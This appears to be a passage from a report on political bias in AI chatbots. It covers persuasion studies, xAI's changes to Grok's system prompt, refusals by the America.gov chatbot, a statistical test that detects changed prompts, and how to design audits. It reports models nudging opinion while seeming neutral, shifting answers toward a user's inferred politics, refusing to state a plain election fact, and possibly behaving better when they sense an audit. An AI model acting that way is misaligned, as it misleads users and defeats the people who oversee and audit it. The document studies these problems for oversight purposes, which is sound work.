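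The liberal model reduced support in both parties for the conservative topics but did not increase support for the liberal ones. The neutral model had already moved both parties in the liberal direction on the liberal topics, leaving little room for a further shift. The neutral model's effect is the result most relevant to defaults, because nobody had told that model to take a side and it declined to take a position on 76 percent of the statements in the Political Compass test. The effect suggests that a model can move opinion while appearing neutral. It doesn't prove that the model was biased, since an unfamiliar policy may look better once somebody explains it.

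In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money between four services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. The table shows how the shares changed, in percentage points, when the model came from the other side:

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
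| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes are in the direction of the model's politics, but only four differ significantly from the changes in the neutral group. The models used similar persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as safety and sacrifice for the conservative model and protecting vulnerable residents for the liberal one. This kind of slant is hard to catch by checking facts.

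In the partisan groups, 54 percent of participants recognised that their model was biased, and Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between their shifts and those of participants who didn't. This is weak evidence that awareness offers no protection, because the groups were small and the researchers did not randomly assign who would notice the bias. Some participants may have noticed it because it was unusually blatant in their model. People who said they knew more about AI than average shifted somewhat less in a few of the comparisons, but this evidence is weak for the same reasons.

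Larger experiments confirm that models can shift the views of people who start on the other side. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran the 2024 election experiments mentioned earlier, in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A warning therefore doesn't fully prevent persuasion, though it may reduce it. To measure any reduction, researchers would have to warn a randomly chosen half of the participants.

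The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), with 76,977 responses from British adults, covering 19 models and 707 political issues. Each model argued for an assigned position in conversations that averaged nine minutes. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, participants ended 9.4 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale, and those who had disagreed at the start ended 15.2 points closer. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

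Two of their other results suggest that whoever sets a default could persuade people on a large scale. Tailoring the argument to information about the participant added less than half a point, so one message for everyone works nearly as well as a personalized one. Later training also mattered more than model size. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about the same size as the August 2024 version but 3.5 points more persuasive, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. A company could therefore make its assistant more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

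These figures are best read as upper limits for a default, because the researchers told the models to persuade, whereas an assistant that leans slightly left when asked about school vouchers isn't trying to change anyone's mind. Most people also read an answer and move on, and conversation was about 40 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a paid survey would keep up long, fact-heavy political discussions. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, an ordinary GPT-4o had no significant effect on how extreme people's views were on average, although that measure could miss a small shift by everyone in the same direction.

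No experiment has measured the effect of a real default over months of use. A shift of half a point would go undetected in most of these studies but could still decide a close election if it reached enough voters and lasted. Nobody knows whether such small effects add up, fade, or are cancelled out by everything else people read.

### How xAI rewrote Grok's default

A provider can also change the default for every user at once, as xAI did repeatedly in 2025. In February, users discovered that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger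 and Barkett, 2025) notes that xAI never released the altered prompt.

The published prompts let outsiders see the next change. In early July, xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. The company deleted the line within days, after Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

*The New York Times* put the same political questions to the version of Grok released in May, before these changes, and the one released in July, after them. According to Brookings, the answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

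The test shows that the answers changed, but not what changed them. Brookings thinks the most likely cause is fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model. But xAI was also editing the prompt in those weeks, and comparing two released versions can't separate the effect of the training from that of the prompt. A tester would have to run the old prompt on the new model and the new prompt on the old one, which is impossible once a company withdraws a version, as xAI has done with Grok 3.

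The new default was also less uniform than the headline result suggests. In Brookings' tests, Grok scored further right on the Political Compass than it had in earlier research, but Pew's quiz on political types still placed it among "establishment liberals". xAI may have changed Grok's answers on the subjects Musk cared about without making it consistently conservative.

Operators can also rewrite a default, with mixed success. Truth Social, the social network owned by Trump's media company, offers a chatbot called Truth Search, which runs on the AI search engine Perplexity. In the Brookings tests, it relied on a handful of conservative outlets yet scored left of centre on both quizzes, so choosing the sources did not change the stance. Arya, from the conservative network Gab, gave right-wing answers to almost every question, but 42.5 percent of its answers changed when the researchers repeated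 the questions. People who use Gab probably know roughly what to expect, whereas Grok users saw no notice in the app that its answers had changed between May and July 2025.

### The America.gov chatbot

On 29 September 2026, President Trump launched a chatbot on America.gov, a website meant to guide people through federal services. The chatbot runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and within hours it had contradicted him. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the chatbot found no sign in official sources of fraud large enough to change the 2020 result. It also attributed recent warming largely to human emissions and said that the Constitution bars anyone from being elected president more than twice.

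Some of the answers then changed. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, according to Weissert, the chatbot began replying that it couldn't answer "political questions" when reporters asked about the 2020 election, his impeachments or his felony convictions. The next morning it told a reporter that it did not provide political commentary, including election results (Lotz, 2026, *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*). It also refused to answer an editor in New Jersey, but told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. In Florida, it gave different responses when asked who won and when asked what federal sources say about who won.

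The refusals were partial and temporary. That day, the chatbot still rejected Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). By the afternoon, Lotz was again getting direct answers about the election, the attack on the Capitol and Barack Obama's birthplace.

Nobody has publicly established the cause. The headline on Weissert's article blames the White House, but The Straits Times called it unclear whether the administration had adjusted the settings. The White House said only that it would keep updating the site to give people accurate information. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, gave Lotz several innocent explanations. An election question may be so close to the chatbot's limit on political subjects that whether it answers is a matter of chance. Gemini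 and Grok may handle the question differently. The site also reuses some stored answers for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the guardrails might also be shaping answers to suit the president or his party.

The repeated wording about "political commentary" suggests that the chatbot had some rule on the subject. It doesn't show who wrote the rule, or whether they wrote it before or during the launch. The conflicting answers on Wednesday don't rule out a deliberate edit, because stored answers could have kept appearing after somebody changed the instructions.

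Whatever the cause, users couldn't fix it, because they couldn't read or replace the system prompt. Refusing to name the winner of an election also withholds a fact rather than an opinion, even though the federal rules described earlier require truthful answers to factual questions. The reach of this default will also grow. At the launch, Trump signed an order requiring agencies to integrate many of their services with the site, according to *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026). From early 2027, people should be able to complete government forms and renewals through it. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's politics can switch to Claude, but no competing provider offers federal services.

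### Detecting a changed prompt from outside

A few screenshots can't show whether a chatbot's instructions have changed, because a model's answers vary anyway. Kröger and Barkett propose a statistical test that needs only the answers. They adapted it from a method that Levin and colleagues developed to find out whether someone had copied a company's secret prompt. It works as follows:

1. The tester writes a few open-ended questions on a sensitive subject, asks each one several times and saves the answers as a baseline.
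2. Later, the tester asks the same questions the same number of times.
3. A separate program turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tester averages the lists in each batch, which gives *μ*₁ for the old answers and *μ*₂ for the new ones.
4. The tester measures how similar the two averages are by the cosine of the angle between them, *s* = (*μ*₁ · *μ*₂) / (‖*μ*₁‖ ‖*μ*₂‖). A value of 1 means that they point in the same direction.
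5. For each question, the tester mixes the old and new answers, splits them at random into two groups and calculates the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows how far apart the averages fall by chance.

If nothing has changed, the split into old and new is no different from a random one. Suppose only 12 of 1,000 random splits produce averages as far apart as the real ones. The *p*-value is then 0.012, below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test detects a change.

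The researchers tried this on pairs of system prompts that were either identical or differed by a hidden addition to one of them. In one experiment, the addition assigned the model a religious belief. In another, it assigned the model belief in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it to let its values guide its answers without mentioning them. The questions were about politics in general, not the theory. The last experiment paired Grok 4's published prompt with a version rewritten from a conservative Christian viewpoint.

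| Hidden change | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious belief | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
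| Rewritten Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Levin and colleagues found that the test can detect the effect of even typing errors in a system prompt. An alarm therefore shows only that the answers have changed, and someone has to read them to find out whether they have moved left or right. A tester who checks an unchanged model every day at a significance threshold of 0.05 should also expect about 18 false alarms a year, so daily testing needs a stricter threshold.

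The method also needs a baseline from before the change, so it can't detect a slant that was there from the first day. Kröger and Barkett tested only edits to the system prompt, and their Grok result comes from repeated runs of a single rewritten prompt, so it provides little evidence about subtler edits or changes in training.

The test would have been difficult to apply to America.gov. A baseline from the first hours could have shown whether the refusals were more than chance. But if the site had started sending more questions to Grok and fewer to Gemini, the test would have flagged a change even if nobody had edited the instructions. Stored answers would also have been a problem, because the test assumes that each answer is newly generated. No analysis of the answers can identify who changed the instructions or why, so investigators would need the site's record of edits.

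### When a default matters much, and when little

A default matters little to a user who knowingly asks for one side's case, like the parent who wants a letter in favour of vouchers. It may also matter little to people with firm opinions who use an assistant mainly for recipes or code.

The default matters much more when users can't change it or have no reason to think they should. Users of America.gov can't change it. People who ask a neutral-sounding assistant about something they know little about, as Fisher and colleagues' participants did with covenant marriage, have no reason to think they should. They are unlikely to write a political instruction because they don't yet have a view to put in it. The option to change a stance is therefore least useful to the people whom the stance may influence most, which seriously weakens the argument that user choice makes the default unimportant.

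Providers hold the data that would show how many users change the default. The most useful figure would be the share of political conversations, rather than of users, in which a saved instruction or a message asks for a political perspective. Providers could also measure how often memory changes a political answer by generating the same answer with memory switched off. It would also help to know who changes the default, because if they are mostly conservatives avoiding a left-leaning model, the default reaches an audience that already tends to agree with it, and its effect on opinion is smaller than its reach suggests.

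Regulators and critics could reasonably worry less about defaults and more about the quality of the options if user instructions shaped half of all political conversations. But if the share is closer to 5 percent, the proportion of Word users who changed a setting, the provider's default largely determines what the public reads.

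## Whether neutrality can be tested when answers depend on the prompt

In June 2026 *The Washington Post* put thirty political questions to six AI models. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers. A critic repeated the test and posted the results online. The figure was about the same with the newspaper's instructions, but it fell to 62 percent without the 30-word limit on answers and to 34 percent with no system prompt. None of the instructions mentioned politics. A promise of neutrality, or a rule that requires it, is hard to enforce if instructions about length and style can more than double the measured slant.

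### What the newspaper and its critic measured

The *Post* used a system prompt to instruct each model to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to mention the prompt, write in the first person or "give the essay a title". A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. For GPT-5.5, 24 answers were left-leaning, 5 contained both positions and 1 was right-leaning. The *Post* also asked every question five times, had another model sort those answers, and found that the share in each category was fairly stable.

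The critic ran the same questions on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed parts of the set-up. The table shows the share of answers that contained only left-leaning arguments. The Decoder also reports the *Post*'s figure for Claude, which presented both sides in its other answers.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s published result | 80% | 43% |
| The critic's rerun, same instructions | About the same | 38% |
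| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No system prompt | 34% | 9% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The 80 percent figure shows which arguments GPT-5.5 includes when it is limited to about two sentences. The 62 percent figure comes from a prompt that allowed a longer answer but kept the other instructions. When the critic tested those instructions separately, the ban on a title seemed to matter more than the reading level, though the difference was within the margin of error. The word "essay" may explain this, because it suggests a text that argues for one side. The 34 percent figure is the closest to a default, but it describes the model that developers reach through OpenAI's interface, while ChatGPT adds OpenAI's own system message and, for many users, memory.

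The *Post* can argue that its comparison was fair because all six models had the same 30-word limit. Gemini presented both sides within that limit more than 90 percent of the time, so the limit doesn't force a model to leave one side out. The critic argues that almost nobody asks for a political answer in 30 words of ninth-grade English, and that a model needs space to correct its own lean. Anthropic similarly told Schaul that the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings.

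The critic's objection to the questions is stronger. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and the *Post* treated "yes" as the right-leaning answer, although most conservatives would reject it. The critic kept only questions on which at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's figure then fell to 16 percent. But this last drop came from changing the set of questions, not the model, and the critic chose the threshold after the *Post* had published its results.

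The critic also had two newer models grade the remaining answers for emphasis. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 21 percent failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration, but 73 percent showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 percent of Claude's. GPT-5.5's answers can therefore look nearly balanced or mostly slanted, depending on whether the grader checks for missing arguments or judges how much weight each argument gets. GPT-5.5 scored further left than Claude on every measure, so the test is better for ranking the two models than for measuring how far either leans.

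### Letting the public judge

Testing neutrality requires someone to decide which arguments count as left or right, and Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let the public decide. In 2025 they had 24 models from eight companies answer thirty political questions, which the *Post* later reused. Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers in pairs, making 180,126 judgements of slant.

Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that people perceived nearly all the leading models as left-leaning. On 18 of the 30 questions, they saw almost every model's answer that way. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven of the eight. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's.

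The survey's rankings do not all match the *Post*'s. DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral in the survey but came close behind OpenAI's in the newspaper's test. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Grok was the most left-leaning model in a later round of the survey, which covered models released by late summer 2025. The *Post*, however, got more right-leaning answers from Grok than from any other model. The tests differed in model versions, answer length and scoring method, so nobody can say which difference caused the disagreement.

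The researchers also tried adding a short instruction to take a neutral stance. In one neutral answer about the death penalty, for instance, a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. With the instruction, people saw less slant in the answers and rated them as better, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models.

A provider that can reduce a model's default slant by adding a sentence to the prompt can't plausibly blame the training data for leaving it there. This also makes a good test score less reassuring, because a provider could add the sentence before an audit and remove it afterwards, and an operator could override it at any time. Testers therefore need to examine the product that people use, including any hidden instructions.

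The fix may also be partly cosmetic. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex" and "careful", and readers may mistake caution for fairness even if the choice of evidence has hardly changed. Hall accepts that an answer people find neutral can be factually wrong. He cites a case from February 2024 in which a user asked Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's tweets had done more harm to society, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide.

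### The federal exception in three cases

The federal ban on intentionally encoded partisan judgements makes an exception for those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". GSA's June 2026 draft clause contained such a ban. The final clause, issued in September, omits it, as Will reported, but the executive order and the budget office's memo keep the ban. An auditor applying the ban would have to decide which slanted answers fall under the exception.

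A congressional liaison at a federal agency asks for the conservative case for school vouchers before a meeting. The order's exception for partisan judgements clearly applies, because the user prompted the slant and can see it. But the order's separate requirement that answers be truthful, as printed in the Federal Register, has no such exception. The briefing can therefore omit the case against vouchers, but it can't include a made-up fall in costs.

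Suppose an education agency runs a chatbot for parents, with a hidden system prompt telling it to stress the benefits of vouchers. If the parents are the end users, the exception does not apply, because they neither asked for this slant nor can see the instruction. But the order never defines "end user", and the agency might claim to be one because it bought the model. Its own instruction would then count as the user's prompt. Vought's memo does not settle the point, and the "end user resources" it describes include developer guides for customers.

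The order also puts the duty on developers, but here the agency wrote the instruction. Vought applies the principles to any language model an agency buys, however the agency later modifies it, but the penalties fall on the vendor. An agency that slanted its own chatbot would have to enforce the rule against itself. GSA's June draft, which still contained the ban, was more specific about how a slant can enter a product, naming fine-tuning, reference documents, system prompts and other settings. It also gave separate duties to four kinds of supplier, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). None of those duties applied to the agency. The simplest remedy would be to publish the prompt where parents would find it, which would arguably make the judgement "readily accessible".

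**A model infers the user's politics from earlier chats.** A federal employee has spent months using an assistant to draft letters for her church, and has complained to it about taxes. When she asks whether vouchers work, the assistant gives her a more favourable answer than it gives a colleague who mentioned his union. Almost every term in the rule is hard to apply to this case.

She did not ask for a slant, but her remarks produced one. If a remark about church counts as prompting, the exception permits any slant traceable to something the user once wrote, which leaves little of the ban. If only a request counts, the exception does not cover the answer, but the ban may not cover it either. The developer intended the assistant to remember things and be helpful. The assistant would have leaned the other way for the colleague, and a habit of agreement learned from human raters is not obviously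 a partisan judgement that somebody chose to encode.

Disclosure doesn't help her much. The system prompt may be neutral, and the vendor has no document describing the slant, because the slant exists only as a difference between her answer and her colleague's. Vought suggests testing pairs of prompts on political topics, but a tester who sends both prompts from an account with no history won't trigger the slant.

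A rule for this case would require that what the model knows about the user's politics not change its position unless the user asks for a perspective. That is close to what OpenAI already tells its models. An outsider could check compliance by asking the same question from two accounts with different stored information about the user's politics. The experiments described earlier put the political clues in the same conversation or prompt, so it is still unclear how strongly stored memories affect answers in real products.

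### What an audit should fix and what it should vary

A score from a single prompt mixes together the model's own lean, its guess about who is asking, and the slant of the question set, as Törnberg and Schimmel explain in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*. An adequate audit separates them by changing one thing at a time:

| Purpose | Hold fixed | Vary |
|---|---|---|
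| Measure the default | No political instructions, nothing about the user | Wording and length of the request |
| Find accommodation | Question and length of conversation | User's politics: unknown, liberal, conservative |
| Measure steering | Question, nothing about the user | Direction and strength of the instruction |
| Find changes over time | Everything above | Model version and date |

Testers need to check the questions before giving them to a model. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 right-leaning and 20 left-leaning statements among the 62 in the Political Compass, so a model that tends to agree with any statement would score right of centre even if it had no political leaning. OpenAI's models did worse on charged questions, so a tester can improve or worsen their overall score by changing the share of those questions.

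For matched users, Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting the default alongside the shift for each kind of asker. Tests of instructions could use graded personas, as Bućan and colleagues did. The researchers want audits to report how far a model moves, whether it moves equally in both directions, where stronger instructions stop working, and how often it refuses regardless of the instruction.

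A test of neutrality should count refusals separately rather than score them as neutral or discard them. Bućan and colleagues recorded refusals, empty replies and technical failures separately and never scored them as neutral. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, an early critique of research on political bias in AI models, objects to a study of 14 models that left out answers when a program could not confidently identify their stance. ChatGPT may have declined to give an opinion in most of the omitted answers.

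If an audit penalised slant but ignored refusals, a model could also score well by refusing to answer. American broadcasters had a similar incentive to stay silent under the Fairness Doctrine, which from 1949 to 1987 required stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics said the doctrine led stations to avoid such issues, as Hall recounts.

The models should answer in free text, since that is what users read, but those answers then have to be graded. Using a model as the grader is cheap, but Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that models predict poorly which answers people will see as biased. Graders also disagree. When Anthropic used GPT-5 to check its own grading on 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though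 one of them, while polite and neutral, did not do what the user had asked.

Hall argues that companies should not grade themselves, because the public won't trust the result. He says large surveys cost too much to run regularly, so he proposes surveying small groups of users and training a model on their ratings. Until such a model works, an auditor could have people from both parties grade a random sample of answers, and use machine grades for the rest only where they match the human grades on the sample.

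Sakhawat and colleagues found that a model's position on political questionnaires did not significantly predict its mistakes in classifying political bias. An agency that wants a model to sort public comments should therefore test it on sorting comments from both sides, whatever its questionnaire score.

Finally, a test result applies only to one version of a model on one date. Fortune (2025) reports that Sarah Cen and colleagues tracked a dozen models during the 2024 American campaign, asking them 12,000 election questions almost daily and collecting more than 16 million answers. An auditor with less money could run the full test on each new version and, between releases, repeat a few questions using Kröger and Barkett's change-detection method.

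### How many conversations an audit needs

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model refuses conservatives more often than liberals, and both refusal rates are somewhere near 50 percent. With *n* conversations in each group, the difference between the two observed rates varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / *n*) = √(0.5 / *n*)

By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that bar, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. The smallest difference *d* that the audit can reliably detect, and the number of conversations it takes, are therefore

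*d* = 2.8 × √(0.5 / *n*)  and  *n* = 0.5 × (2.8 / *d*)²

For a difference of 10 points, *d* is 0.1 and *n* is 0.5 × 28², or about 390 conversations per group. With 50 per group, the standard error is 10 points and the smallest detectable difference is 28 points. An audit of that size would miss a 10-point difference about five times in six.

Timoneda ran 50 conversations for each type of user, which was enough to detect Claude's 30-point gap on abortion between strong conservatives and strong liberals, but many smaller gaps could have gone unnoticed. A gap of a given size takes fewer conversations to detect when refusals are rare. Distinguishing a 5 percent refusal rate from a 15 percent rate takes about 140 conversations per group.

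These numbers are valid only if the conversations are independent. Asking 39 questions ten times each does not give 390 independent results, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. The last row of the critic's table has this problem because it uses 95 answers from each model, apparently 19 questions asked five times. An auditor with a fixed budget usually learns more by writing new questions than by repeating old ones.

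The design above has 21 combinations of three kinds of user and seven instructions (none, and three strengths in each direction). At 390 conversations per combination, testing one model takes 8,190 conversations, or 81,900 if the auditor wants a separate verdict on each of ten topics. Cen and colleagues collected far more than that, so generating the answers is feasible, but having people read them all isn't. This is another reason to check a machine grader against a sample graded by people.

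An audit can miss a gap between the two groups if it is too small, so finding no significant gap does not show that the model treated them equally. Even if the model treats both groups exactly alike, a company needs about 1,700 conversations per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that any gap is below 5 points.

### Why an audit can't certify neutrality

A certificate of neutrality would cover every question, user and wording, including those the auditor never tried. To generalise from a sample, an auditor must usually draw it from a known population, but nobody has a list of the political conversations people will have with a model next year. The result also depends heavily on the sample. The critic moved GPT-5.5 from about 80 percent to 16 percent by changing the format and the questions, so a provider and its opponents could each pick the conditions that suit them.

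Models' answers also vary randomly, which Lawfare cites as another obstacle to enforcing the federal standard. This is a smaller problem, because auditors can average the answers over repeated runs, but repetition doesn't correct for a badly chosen prompt. Auditors can't solve that by finding a neutral prompt, because any wording may suggest some kind of asker. In Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment, models usually inferred that the asker was a researcher, and a model that does so in an audit might behave better than it would with ordinary users.

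Even unlimited testing would not settle what counts as neutral. Hall thinks contested political issues have no ground truth, so a tester can only compare answers with one another. A model that always presents both sides and then always recommends the left-wing policy would score perfectly on the *Post*'s measure, but few conservatives would call it neutral. There is no good answer to this argument when it is applied to certificates of neutrality, because an auditor who issues one has chosen a definition and a set of prompts that reasonable people could reject.

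Unequal treatment is much easier to establish, because the auditor doesn't need to know where neutral is. Investigators have long tested landlords by sending matched applicants who differ only in race and checking whether only one gets a viewing. In the biography experiment described earlier, Llama 4 Scout refused conservatives more than four times as often as liberals. Whatever the right refusal rate is, it can hardly depend on the user's politics. One well-documented gap like this is enough to refute a claim of equal treatment, though passing any number of such tests would not prove neutrality.

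The comparison still takes some judgement. One of two scripts that look like mirror images may be more extreme, as when one user opposes abortion even to save the mother's life and the other wants it legal. An auditor can reduce this problem by having people from both parties rate the scripts for extremity beforehand. Some differences between the answers are also harmless, such as an example chosen to suit the reader. And a model can treat all users equally by giving them the same slanted answer, which only the test of the default would reveal.

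An auditor could still honestly certify a narrower claim. For example, the auditor could report that a named version of a model, tested in a given month on 20 listed topics, refused matched liberal and conservative users at rates within 5 percentage points of each other, and that readers from both parties approved of its default answers about equally. A buyer could include this claim in a contract, and a critic could check it by rerunning the test.
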